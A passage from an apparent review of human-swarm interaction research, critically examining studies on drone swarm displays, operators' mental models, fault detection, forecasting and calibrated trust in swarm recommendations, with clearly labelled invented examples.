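The experiment did not assign people to displays at random. Everyone who used the individual display took part at Oregon State University, and everyone who used the summary display at Vanderbilt University. The displays also ran on different software and monitors of different sizes. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the people, the equipment or the training as well as the display.

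The researchers measured some of these differences, but the measured differences don't explain the result. The Oregon State group rated themselves better at video games and scored slightly higher on a spatial reasoning test, and both should have helped them if they had any effect.

Practice is a more serious concern. According to *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, which analyses the same experiments, the Vanderbilt participants used both the decision algorithm in the comparison and another one, in random order. Some of them had therefore completed a full trial with the other algorithm before the trial used in the comparison.

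The groups may also have answered different mixes of questions. Roundtree and colleagues say each person answered four comprehension questions, but the lowest score with the summary display was 60 per cent, which is impossible with four questions.

The gaps are large, at 16 to 33 percentage points, and all favour the summary display. The summary probably helped, but showing how much would require randomly assigning people from one university to the displays.

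### When the display and the algorithm interact

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* tested whether the summary display would still be better if the drones behaved differently. It added trials in which the drones could search and assess sites but not build up agreement. The operator had to direct their support and make the final choice. The participants were the same 56 people as in the first comparison, so the study extends that comparison but does not independently replicate it.

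| Average result | Individual, drones build agreement | Summary, drones build agreement | Individual, operator builds agreement | Summary, operator builds agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions correct | 59% | 92% | 80% | 94% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 72% | 88% | 65% | 91% |
| Projection questions correct | 65% | 90% | 52% | 77% |
| Value of the chosen site | 90.3 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
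| Workload (out of 100) | 62 | 57 | 60 | 51 |

The summary display gave operators the best situation awareness at every level with both algorithms. When the operator had to build the agreement, it also led to significantly better sites and lower workload.

Operators predicted the swarm's behaviour less accurately when they had more control. With the summary display, correct answers to projection questions fell significantly, from 90 to 77 per cent, when operators had to bring the swarm to agreement themselves. The researchers suggest that an algorithm built to choose the best site was easier to predict because it did what operators expected. Practice can't explain the fall, because the trials with more operator control always came last, when practice should have improved the answers.

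With the individual display, perception rose from 59 to 80 per cent in the later trials, perhaps partly because of practice. The gap between the displays shrank to 14 points for perception but stayed at 24 points for projection. If practice caused the improvement, people can learn to find information among hundreds of dots but still struggle to use it to predict what a collective will do.

In the study, no combination of display and agreement method was best at everything. If an operator mainly needs to foresee the outcome, the results support using the summary display with drones that build their own agreement. Workload was lowest when operators used the summary display and built the agreement themselves.

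### Which part of the summary helped?

Operators with the summary display may have answered better partly because they were reading exact numbers in the windows rather than interpreting the coloured icons. Roundtree and colleagues report that these operators kept more windows open, and that 16 of the 24 possible probe questions relied on information in the windows.

The summary display was slightly more cluttered on average because its windows covered more of the screen than the drones did, yet its users gave more accurate answers. All 800 dots together took up about 2.5 per cent of the screen, while a single window about a site took up 1.6 per cent. Covered area is a poor measure of distraction because a still window can take up as much space as a crowd of moving dots.

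The level of support for a site, shown in the windows, probably misled some operators. When an operator told a collective to abandon a site, some drones could be lost and never receive the order, so the window kept showing a little support for the site. Some operators sent the order again, although once was enough. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support immediately, because operators expect that. This would stop the repeated orders but also hide the lost drones. A message such as "site abandoned, three drones out of contact" would be more accurate.

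The summary display did not clearly help operators reject bad sites. On average, operators using it told a collective to abandon its best site 44 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent with the individual display, but the difference was not significant. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the green half of each icon was too small to show a site's value clearly.

### Several operators sharing the robots

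When two people share a group of robots, each also needs to know what the other is doing. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 students in nine pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area with nine real robots. Each student gave commands through a tablet that drew virtual objects over the camera image.

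Every pair played four games, in random order, with a different "transparency mode" in each:

- **None:** operators could send commands but received no information from the interface.
- **Central:** an arrow and a short text on each robot showed its direction and task. Operators also saw their partner's commands for the robots and objects in view.
- **Peripheral:** panels at the edges of the screen showed which robots and objects were active, and a log listed the partner's last three actions.
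- **Mixed:** the screen showed all of this information.

After each game, participants rated the interface. The table lists some of the ratings that differed significantly between the modes.

| Rating | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Amount of information | Mixed; central and peripheral tied; none |
| Understanding the partner's intentions | Mixed; peripheral; central; none |
| Understanding what the robots were doing | Central; peripheral; mixed; none |
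| Clarity of the information | Central; peripheral; mixed; none |
| Least effort | Mixed; central; peripheral; none |
| Least frustration | Peripheral; mixed; central; none |
| Overall trust | Peripheral; mixed; central and none tied |

The mixed mode received the highest possible preference score, so all 18 participants must have ranked it first. Yet they felt they understood the robots better with either half of the information alone. Seeing both halves together seems to have helped them follow their partner but made the robots a little harder to follow.

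This last difference is uncertain. The test shows that at least two of the four modes differed, but not that every mode differed from the next. The mode without information came last or joint last on every rating in the table, so it may account for much of the result.

The pairs' scores did not differ significantly between modes. Patel and colleagues think learning hid any effect, since pairs improved from game to game. Nine pairs are also too few to detect a small difference. The researchers asked participants how well they understood the situation but did not test their understanding with probes, so the experiment shows which information people liked, but not what they learned from it.

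Operators who worked from a distance had similar preferences. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), by Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, the mixed mode was again the most usable, followed by the central mode, and operators found the peripheral mode the most cumbersome. The gap between central and peripheral had been small in the first study, where ten people preferred central and eight preferred peripheral.

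### Dots or a heat map

A heat map colours each part of the map according to how many robots are there. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (2021), Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, one with the drones as black dots and the other as a heat map. Participants rated both displays, then chose which they would prefer in different situations.

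| Situation | Prefer dots | Prefer heat map | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 | Yes |
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 | Yes |
| Little time | 28 | 72 | Yes |
| Showing movement and coverage | 31 | 69 | Yes |
| Plenty of time | 43 | 57 | No |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 | No |
| Transparency to the operator | 44 | 56 | No |

These preferences make sense. If one of 50 drones stops, its dot stands still while the others move, but a heat map only becomes slightly darker in one area. A heat map is better for showing that no drone has visited the north bank of the river, because the operator can see the pale area without checking 50 dots.

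Participants only watched recordings. They didn't control the drones, look for a fault or work under time pressure, so their answers are guesses about what would help. Everyone also saw the dots first, which may have affected the ratings. The heat map's higher scores for usability and acceptance are also opinions.

Researchers could directly test whether people remember a swarm's location more accurately from dots or from a heat map by reusing the questions from *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025). In that study, 31 people guided simulated robots past hazards. The researchers paused each five-minute task twice and asked 14 questions each time. For some questions, participants marked cells on a map and received partial credit for close answers.

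Divband Soorati and colleagues later built an interface with two heat maps. A "belief map" shows the drones' estimate of where there is a disaster, and a "confidence map" shows how certain that estimate is for each area. Drones exchange and combine their maps when they meet, and confidence fades over time unless a drone revisits the area.

The operator can also steer the swarm by editing the confidence map. Drones move towards areas of low confidence and away from areas of high confidence, so the operator can keep them away from a power line, for example, by raising the confidence there. This lets people see and steer the swarm on one map, but the edits make the map less reliable as a display. The area around the power line will look thoroughly searched even if no drone has been there, and another operator who receives the map could easily be misled. Showing the operator's edits in a different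 colour would avoid this.

### Motion that reveals a goal

The individual display in the 2020 experiment had one advantage over the icons. As support for a site grew, the drones flying between the site and the hub formed a visible stream. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators could judge a site's support from these streams without opening a window.

Legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal, is not always the most predictable. Suppose a school and a hospital lie in almost the same direction from a swarm's hub. An operator who knows the swarm is going to the hospital will expect it to fly straight there. But someone who doesn't know can't tell from a straight path which building it is heading for. A path that curves away from the school early on is more legible, though less predictable.

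Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa gave a standard way of measuring this for single robots in 2013. Their formula rewards motion that reveals the goal early:

legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(goal | motion up to time t) / Σ (T − t)

Here T is the duration of the whole movement, and P is the probability an observer gives to the correct goal after watching until time t. For example, if a flight lasts four minutes and an observer judges its goal at the start and after one, two and three minutes, the judgements have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

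| Path to the hospital | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Curved away from the school | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The probabilities can come from a mathematical model of an observer or from real people. For instance, researchers can show people a video, ask them to stop it when they think they know the goal, and record how soon they answer and whether they are right. Tests with people are better evidence, because a model may assume that observers notice things that real observers miss.

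A swarm has more ways to signal its goal than a single robot. It can spread out, draw together, turn in unison or change its rhythm. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Kim and Follmer in which such group cues could be more informative than the robots' paths. It also cites 2024 work by Capelli, Santos and Sabattini that extends legibility from where a group is going to how its members are coordinating.

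An operator can use these signals only if the display preserves them. A rectangle that shows how many drones support a site shows none of the group's movement, and a heat map may blur a quick turn. An operator who has to recognise a swarm's goal from its motion therefore needs the dots, or a summary that moves with the swarm.

### What audiences saw in expressive swarms

Imran and colleagues studied people who watched the robots directly, without a display. Artists and engineers staged public performances that typically used 12 tabletop robots about 2 centimetres across, four flying robots in 30-centimetre cages, and six wheeled robots as large as people, with moving arms.

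All three groups ran the same program for some behaviours. In "Fireworks" the robots repeatedly gather and scatter, and in "Pursuit" they settle into a circle. The researchers first checked whether these patterns survived on different robots. They measured the angle α between each robot's direction of movement and the direction straight out from the group's centre, and averaged

ψ = cos 2α

over all moving robots. A robot moving straight out or straight in has a value of 1, and one circling the centre has a value of −1.

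| Group | ψ in Fireworks | ψ in Pursuit | Length of one Fireworks cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.65 | −0.90 | 12.0 s |
| Wheeled | 0.57 | −0.61 | 7.6 s |
| Flying | 0.16 | −0.19 | 26.9 s |

The signs are correct in every group, so both patterns were still present. But they were much less distinct in the flying robots, which should make them harder to tell apart by eye.

The rhythm changed because the program counted steps instead of seconds. The wheeled and flying robots needed almost the same number of steps per cycle, about 158, but the wheeled robots took 21 steps a second and the flying ones 5.9. An operator who had learned to recognise a signal by its rhythm in one swarm might miss it in another running the same code.

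Fifty-four people filled in a questionnaire after one of three performances. They saw meaning more easily in the movements of the tabletop robots than in those of the other two groups, with about four times the odds of a higher rating. They also found the tabletop robots more sympathetic and less hostile.

People compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells and schools of fish, and often thought the robots were cooperating. The flying robots seemed curious to some people and threatening to others. The wheeled robots reminded people of dancers and swans, but also of aggressive machines dominating the human performers. People who saw meaning in a movement did not always like it.

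Imran and colleagues call the difference between a swarm's actual organisation and what an observer infers the "perceptual gap". Their questionnaire shows that people interpreted the groups differently, but it does not measure the size of this gap. Respondents did not have to identify a goal or name the pattern they had seen, so their answers could not be marked right or wrong. The groups also differed in size, sound, costume and staging, so movement alone may not have caused the different reactions.

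The results still matter for the flood, because the people on the roofs will see the drones without any display. Drones that gather above a roof to mark it for rescuers could frighten the people on it. Designers would need to test whether people understand such a signal and how it makes them feel.

### When more information gets in the way

Higher-quality images do not always help operators make better decisions. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), 120 people identified casualties in images from a swarm. One group had only low-quality images, while the other could also request high-quality ones. Having this option increased workload and trust in the swarm, but the number of correctly identified casualties did not differ significantly between the groups. Designers who measured only trust might have concluded that the better images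 helped.

Extra information is more likely to help if it reaches operators when they need it. Roundtree and colleagues describe a 2009 US Army study in which a swarm's display used colours, written and spoken messages, and vibration to point out changes. Operators identified and responded to signals faster, with 99.9 per cent accuracy and less workload. This is strong evidence that using several senses can help people notice an alert, although noticing an alert is easier than knowing what the swarm will do next.

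For choosing among sites, the evidence favours a summary of each collective, with exact numbers available on request. This is the only task here for which probes showed that a summary improved operators' knowledge. Heat maps are a reasonable choice for checking coverage, and dots for finding a faulty robot, but so far these recommendations rest on preferences. Operators who share robots want to see each other's actions, though this information may draw attention away from the robots.

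The operator in the flood has several of these tasks at once. An icon could show that the school has 45 supporters, but not that the flock is dividing around the church tower. A heat map would show two dense areas with a gap between them, and dots would show which drones are drifting out of range. The operator could keep the icons and heat map on screen and switch on the dots for one area when something looks wrong. Divband Soorati and colleagues similarly suggest showing individual drones alongside the heat map as a diagnostic tool. The operator could also switch on the 20-second forecast described earlier when messages are delayed.

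## Do operators form accurate models of swarm behaviour?

Even when a display shows operators the right facts, they need an accurate mental model to interpret them. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it from what people can do. Five abilities are relevant, and an operator may have some without the others.

| Ability | A question that would test it in the flood |
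|---|---|
| Recognising a pattern | Is the flock gathering, spreading out or travelling together? |
| Tracking changes | Which drones have left the flock in the last minute? |
| Finding a fault | Which drone is pulling the flock off course? |
| Forecasting the next state | Where will the flock be in 30 seconds? |
| Predicting the effect of a different command | Would the flock stay together if you turned it east now instead of north? |

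People can often recognise or extrapolate a movement by eye without knowing what produces it. To compare two commands, however, an operator needs some idea of how the robots respond, because they will see the result of only one command and have to work out the other.

### Why success does not prove that the model is right

Suppose that only ten of 200 drones receive the operator's headings, and the rest copy their neighbours. An operator who believes that all 200 receive them can still steer an intact flock well, because the whole flock turns either way. The mistake shows only when the flock splits. If, say, 80 drones become separated and none of the ten is among them, those 80 will fly straight on when the operator orders everyone to turn.

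In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) measured how closely operators' knowledge of a swarm's state was related to their success in steering it. Twenty-one people steered 256 simulated robots around obstacles to a goal 80 metres away. The simulation paused three times in each trial, and participants drew the area the swarm covered and its average heading. People with more accurate estimates reached the goal sooner, but accuracy accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in time. The obstacles were placed randomly in each trial, which probably hid part of the relationship.

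One of the four displays showed only scattered "leader" robots from across the swarm. With this display, participants reached the goal about as fast as when they could see every robot, but they estimated the swarm's position significantly less accurately. A rough idea of where the swarm was seems to have been enough for steering. Participants estimated only the swarm's current position, so their estimates don't show whether they understood why it turned when it did.

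A poor result can also come from an operator whose knowledge is good. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on pilots who had better situation awareness in a new fighter aircraft but still performed below expectations, partly because they hadn't adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

### Recognising a pattern

People are good at recognising common swarm patterns, even when most of the robots aren't taking part. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested how well people recognise rendezvous (robots gathering), flocking, and dispersion (robots spreading out).

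In the experiment described in Walker's dissertation, 72 people recruited online watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In the first video of each pattern, half of the robots moved at random. After a correct answer, the random share in the next video of that pattern rose halfway to 100 per cent, first to 75 and then to 87.5. After a mistake, it fell halfway back to 50.

On average, participants could still recognise a pattern when 85 per cent of the 2,048 robots were moving at random and only about 300 were following the rule. Rendezvous was significantly easier to recognise than the other two patterns. Several participants said they had let their eyes go out of focus and watched the whole picture instead of single robots.

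Participants who watched for longer before answering also recognised flocking despite more random movement. Walker attributes this to the time a flock needs to agree on a direction. But participants chose when to answer, so the more careful ones may simply have watched for longer.

The participants sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. They answered correctly less often for videos in which every robot moved at random than for any of the real patterns. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because each real pattern began at a level that everyone recognised, while the random videos had no easy version. Still, the error could be dangerous, because an operator who sees order in random movement may fail to intervene when a swarm has lost its coordination.

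The task was also easier than recognising a pattern in the flood would be, because participants knew which three patterns to expect and each video contained at most one. A real flock might split, or half of it might gather while the other half travels on. Someone who correctly answers "flocking" may also not know which rule holds the flock together.

### Tracking changes

A swarm's size can change during a mission as robots fail, leave to recharge or arrive from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (April 2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how well people keep track of such a swarm.

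Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock of drones, each in one of four colours. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. At the end, participants chose the colour of the missing drone and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to measure how many moving things a person can follow at once. They did not intend the task to imitate a real failure, which software could often report automatically.

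Sixteen people saw clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. Another 18 people saw clips of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The researchers then tested whether the size of the previous flock affected people's answers. For example, they compared answers about 12 drones after a clip of 10 or 14 with answers about 12 drones after another clip of 12.

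| Change from the previous clip | Effect on accuracy | Effect on workload ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | Little difference between increases and decreases | Same or lower after an increase; same or higher after a decrease |
| 4 drones | No clear pattern | Similar to a change of 2, but weaker after a decrease |
| 8 drones | Lower after an increase; higher after a decrease | No consistent effect |
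| 12 drones | Similar to a change of 8 | No consistent effect |

When flock size changed only slightly, people tended to find a flock more work if the previous one had been larger, although they were about as accurate. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue" and suggest that the earlier effort had not worn off. It could also come from habit in how people use a rating scale. Someone who has just rated the workload of 14 drones at 5 may also give 12 drones a 5. Habit would also explain why a flock received lower ratings after a smaller one.

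The conclusion about large changes is weaker. In the April version, Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved closer to it. The July version gives a different prediction, that a large jump "resets" the operator and returns workload towards normal. This prediction fits the results, but it seems to have been written after them and needs to be tested in a new experiment.

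The researchers plotted accuracy and workload for every flock size but report no significance tests. With so few participants, some of the patterns may be due to chance. Guessing would also give the right colour a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers "balanced" the colours. If this means that each flock had equal numbers of each colour, a participant could have found the answer by counting, without seeing a drone vanish. A flock of eight would start with two drones of each colour, so the missing drone's colour would be the one with only one drone left.

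Controlling more robots also changes how a task feels. In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people sat beside an arena with 15 real wheeled robots. Between 1 and 15 of the robots moved, and participants tried to keep those from leaving the arena. Their only control was a button that made the robots turn.

In Kaduk and colleagues' study, participants generally found the task harder and felt more emotionally aroused when more robots were moving. Time seemed to pass more slowly with one moving robot than with any larger number. Participants also felt less "flow", or absorption in the task, with one robot than with most of the larger groups. The researchers asked only about these experiences and how long each trial had lasted. They did not ask what the robots were doing or would do next, so the results can't show whether people understand a larger swarm less well.

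### Finding a fault

An operator may notice that a swarm is going wrong without being able to tell which robot is responsible. Pang and Liu (2020) studied this in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, in which 50 people recruited online watched videos of six simulated drones. One drone had a failing motor that slowed it down and pushed it sideways.

To keep the flock together, each drone set its velocity to the average of its own and its neighbours' velocities. The healthy drones therefore copied part of the fault and looked faulty too. For example, if three healthy drones are flying north and a faulty one is heading 40 degrees east of north at the same speed, all within range of one another, averaging their headings once turns the healthy drones 10 degrees off course. In the videos, the fault turned the whole group between 19 and 40 degrees away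 from its planned direction.

| Task in the video | Found the affected group of drones | Singled out the faulty drone | Average rating of how easy this was (5 = very easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a new inspection site | 51% | 11% | 3.75 |
| Diverting to a car accident | 41% | 17% | 3.99 |

Participants were significantly more likely to report a fault in these videos than in those where software limited the faulty drone's influence, so they could tell that something was wrong. But someone picking one of the six drones at random would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so there is little sign that participants could identify the faulty drone from its own movement. This comparison is rough, because Pang and Liu don't explain how many drones a participant could select. Participants rated the task as fairly easy, although many of them had failed at it.

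People also have trouble judging how badly a swarm is doing. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which people watched flocks and judged whether robots had stopped moving in agreement with the rest, and to what extent. People were again not competent at either judgement.

The same skill could explain both this result and how well people did in the recognition study. If a flock is still recognisable when 85 per cent of its robots move at random, it will probably look healthy when only 30 per cent have dropped out. An operator who judges the flock by its overall pattern could miss the loss of 60 drones.

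Capiola and colleagues found that the clusters that formed in a simulated swarm correlated with the swarm's reliability. Software could therefore mark the clusters on a display so that operators don't have to judge them by eye. The researchers say the method needs more work before it can run in real time.

### Forecasting the next state

In their other 2016 study, *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara asked people to predict where a swarm would end up. According to Walker's dissertation, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots gather, flock or disperse for 30 seconds. At any time during the trial, participants could use a touch screen to draw or redraw the area they expected the robots to cover at the end.

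The score was

accuracy = area in both shapes / area in either shape

where one shape is the participant's drawing and the other is the smallest outline without dents that contains all of the robots. A perfect drawing scores 100 per cent, and one that misses the robots completely scores 0.

| Pattern | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 65.8% | 63.1% |
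| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

Dispersion may not have been the easiest pattern to foresee, because the formula gives large shapes a higher score for the same error. Suppose a swarm ends up in a square 10 metres wide, and a drawing of it has the right size and shape but is 4 metres too far to one side. The score is 6/14, or 43 per cent. If the square is 40 metres wide, the same 4-metre error gives 36/44, or 82 per cent. Walker makes a similar point about small errors in drawing.

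The low score for early predictions about flocking is more informative. A gathering or spreading swarm stays roughly where it is, but a flock can travel a long way, and nobody can tell where until its robots begin to agree on a direction. If the flock in the example finished in a 10-metre square, a score of 25 per cent would mean the drawing was about 6 metres out of place. Operators usually need a forecast most early on, while they can still change the outcome.

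Participants predicted the final state about as well from an ellipse around the swarm and a mark at its centre (51.2 per cent on average) as from a display of every robot (50.5 per cent). Two displays that showed only leader robots were significantly worse, at 45.5 and 46.9 per cent. When Walker counted only predictions from the first 15 seconds, the overall difference between the displays disappeared, although some differences remained for gathering and dispersing swarms. The better displays may therefore have helped people mainly when the swarm had nearly finished moving.

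Participants clearly preferred seeing every robot, but their predictions were no more accurate than when they saw the ellipse. Walker's tests treated more than 1,600 predictions from 26 people as independent, and the tests in Roundtree and colleagues' comparison of displays treated repeated answers from the same people in the same way.

Two further studies used simpler tasks. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, from 2019, represented swarms as groups of triangles and asked people where the centre of a moving group would be later. The researchers had already found that people misjudge the centre of a motionless group, placing it too far in the direction the triangles seem to be heading. An operator with this bias might think a flock is closer to the bridge than it is.

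In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023), people followed a swarm on a screen until something hid it from view, then clicked to show where and when they expected it to be. Changing how the swarm was controlled had little effect on how people perceived it. This suggests that people can predict a swarm's path without noticing which rules the robots follow, at least while its behaviour stays the same.

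### What changed with practice

Wattearachchi and colleagues wanted a systematic way to decide what an operator should know. They used a method called goal-directed task analysis, which produces probe questions in five steps:

1. List the operator's goals, such as limiting damage to the robots.
2. Divide each goal into sub-goals, such as keeping robots from getting trapped between obstacles.
3. List the decisions that each sub-goal requires, such as how to help trapped robots.
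4. List what the operator needs to know at each level of situation awareness. For trapped robots, this is where they are, which region has the most of them, and how many more could get trapped in the next few seconds.
5. Turn these items into questions.

The researchers then tried the questions on the 31 people who took part in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*. That companion paper describes them as mostly students, 25 of them aged 25 to 34. Each participant watched a ten-minute training video, then used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. They could mark dangerous areas for the robots to avoid and swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

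Hazards appeared in random places, moved from place to place like a patrol, or spread like a fire. Participants did one task with each kind of hazard and then repeated all three in a different order. When the researchers paused a task to ask their questions, they hid the screen and let participants answer "I don't know", which should have reduced guessing.

Performance was the distance between the target and the centre of the robots that still worked, so a smaller distance was better. Participants also rated their own understanding on three items, worth up to 21 points in total.

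| Hazards | Median distance, first and second attempts | Change in performance | Own rating of understanding | Overall probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 m, then 2.5 m | Significantly better | Rose from 14 to 16 | No significant change |
| Moving | 2.4 m, then 9.5 m | Significantly worse | No significant rise | No significant change |
| Spreading | 18.3 m, then 11.9 m | Not significant | Rose from 15 to 17 | No significant change |

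Performance improved in one task and worsened in another, while the probes showed no significant change in what participants knew. In two tasks, participants felt they understood more. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that people can learn to use the interface, and this conclusion is reasonable for random hazards. But the results give no evidence that practice improved participants' knowledge of the swarm. Participants may instead have become faster at marking areas on the tablet.

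The performance measure also has problems. It leaves out robots that hazards have disabled, so a participant who lost 19 robots and got the last one to the target would score a perfect distance of zero. Robots spread evenly around the target would also score zero, because their centre would be on it.

Comparing people with one another gives a different result. In the second attempt, participants with higher probe scores tended to get the robots closer to the target, with a moderate correlation of −0.61 (negative because a smaller distance is better). The link was stronger for perception and projection questions than for comprehension questions. People who are attentive or good with tablets may both answer the probes well and control the robots well, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing more caused better performance. The researchers chose to analyse the second attempt partly because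 it had more significant correlations, which probably exaggerates the link.

### Problems with measures of what people know

The same experiment illustrates a weakness of self-ratings. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which calculates a score as

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Here "demand" is how much attention the situation requires, and "supply" is how much the person feels able to give. If someone rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 20, the score is 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. If the task then feels easier and they lower their demand rating to 8, the score rises to 27, even though their rating of understanding has not changed.

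Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between self-rated awareness and the probe score, which they interpret to mean that people who knew more also felt more aware. But higher numbers are better on both measures, so either the minus sign is a mistake or participants who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with performance.

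Probes measure knowledge more directly, but only the knowledge covered by their questions. To decide how to help the trapped robots in the example, the operator needs to know what the robots will do after a swipe and whether a swipe in another direction would be better. The list of things to know includes where the trapped robots are and how many more may join them, but neither of these predictions. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly and still push the robots into the next obstacle.

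The projection questions have a similar gap. They cover how many robots will reach the target, enter hazards or get trapped in the next few seconds, and a person can answer them by extending the swarm's current movement, as in the forecasting studies. The high projection scores that Roundtree and colleagues found with a summary display also came from questions about what the swarm would do, not what it would have done after a different command.

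The experiments on timing commands, and the one by Boggess and colleagues on predicting four robots, come closer to testing this ability. But operators can time commands well by using a rule of thumb, and four robots are much simpler than a flock.

The experiments also provide little evidence about experienced operators. Most participants were students, people from around a university or online workers, and none of the studies was designed around emergency crews. Training was a short video or a few practice trials, sessions lasted a few hours at most, and several tasks involved only watching recordings. Apart from Kaduk and colleagues, who didn't test understanding, the researchers used simulated robots or shapes on a screen. An experienced drone crew might find faults much more reliably, or habits learned from flying single aircraft might mislead them about swarms.

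### A test of what would have happened

Researchers can save the state of a simulated swarm and continue from it with different commands. They can then check an operator's answer about what the swarm would have done under a command that nobody gave. These studies did not use this method.

Suppose that participants have practised steering the flood search. The simulation stops while the flock is still recovering from a turn, and they answer two questions:

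- If you order the flock east now, how likely is it to split within a minute?
- If you wait 20 seconds and then give the same order, how likely is it to split in the minute after that?

The researchers then run each version 100 times from the saved moment, with different random errors in the drones' movement. The invented results below compare two operators.

| | Order east now | Wait 20 seconds | Difference |
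|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chance of a split | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Operator A's answer | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Operator B's answer | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Operator B forecasts more accurately, with an error of 10 points on each question compared with operator A's 20. But operator B thinks that waiting makes no difference, while operator A is right about how much it helps. An ordinary projection score would rank B above A, even though A is more likely to choose the better command. The test should therefore score operators' forecasts separately from the differences they predict between commands.

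A few precautions would make the scores more meaningful. Waiting should make things worse in some of the saved moments, so that nobody can succeed by always answering "wait". In others, common mistakes should lead to different predictions than the correct model does. Suppose 80 drones are behind the tower and none of them is among the ten that receive orders. An operator who thinks that every drone hears the command will predict that the 80 turn, while someone with the right model will predict that they fly on. Participants should get no feedback between questions, because it would teach them the answers.

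Researchers should also change the swarm after training, for instance by making the drones align more strongly, and tell participants what changed. Participants with an accurate model should be able to adjust their answers, while those who have memorised what usually happens will probably repeat their old ones.

The simulated percentages are only as accurate as the simulation, and researchers cannot return a real swarm to an earlier state to try the other command. With physical robots, they could instead create similar situations many times, choose between the two commands at random, and compare the average outcomes with operators' predictions. This would take many flights, so it makes sense to use the simulator first and then check a few of its most important results outdoors.

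## Do operators rely on a swarm when they should?

An operator who can't fully foresee what a swarm will do still has to decide whether to rely on it. Researchers often study this decision by asking people how much they trust the swarm. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving drones to search by themselves.

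Trust and reliance can differ, as when an operator who distrusts the drones accepts their advice because there is no time to check it. Too much trust can be as harmful as too little. Hussein and Abbass describe an experiment in which people in an emergency evacuation followed a robot even when it took a roundabout route to the exit.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the drones in the flood recommend sending a boat to a roof where someone may be stranded. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it.

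| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Swarm is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection (under-reliance) |
| **Swarm is wrong** | Wrong acceptance (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

Reliance is calibrated when the operator accepts correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. It is not enough for the acceptance rate to match the share of recommendations that are correct. If 70 of 100 recommendations are correct and the operator accepts 70 at random, they will accept about 21 wrong ones and reject about 21 correct ones. That makes about 42 errors, compared with 30 for an operator who accepts everything.

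Average trust can also rise while decisions get worse. In the invented results below, a new display presents the same 100 recommendations in a more confident tone.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 10) | 5 | 7 |
| Right recommendations accepted (of 70) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 30) | 24 | 12 |
| Total errors | 16 | 22 |

The total alone doesn't show which display is better, because some errors do more harm than others. With the new display, the operator leaves 4 people on roofs instead of 10, but sends 18 boats to empty roofs instead of 6. If leaving one person behind is as bad as five wasted trips, the new display does less harm despite the extra errors. Researchers therefore need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

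### Trusting a good record or trusting the evidence

*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) did report them separately. Thirty-two people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target based on what the drones had sensed, and the researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were.

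Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a swarm's reliability affects reliance through trust. In this one, the statistical analysis supported that explanation. Participants trusted a more reliable swarm more, and higher trust was associated with more reliance. But the researchers set the swarm's reliability and only measured trust, so something else that changes with reliability, such as a participant's running count of the swarm's mistakes, could have affected both trust and reliance.

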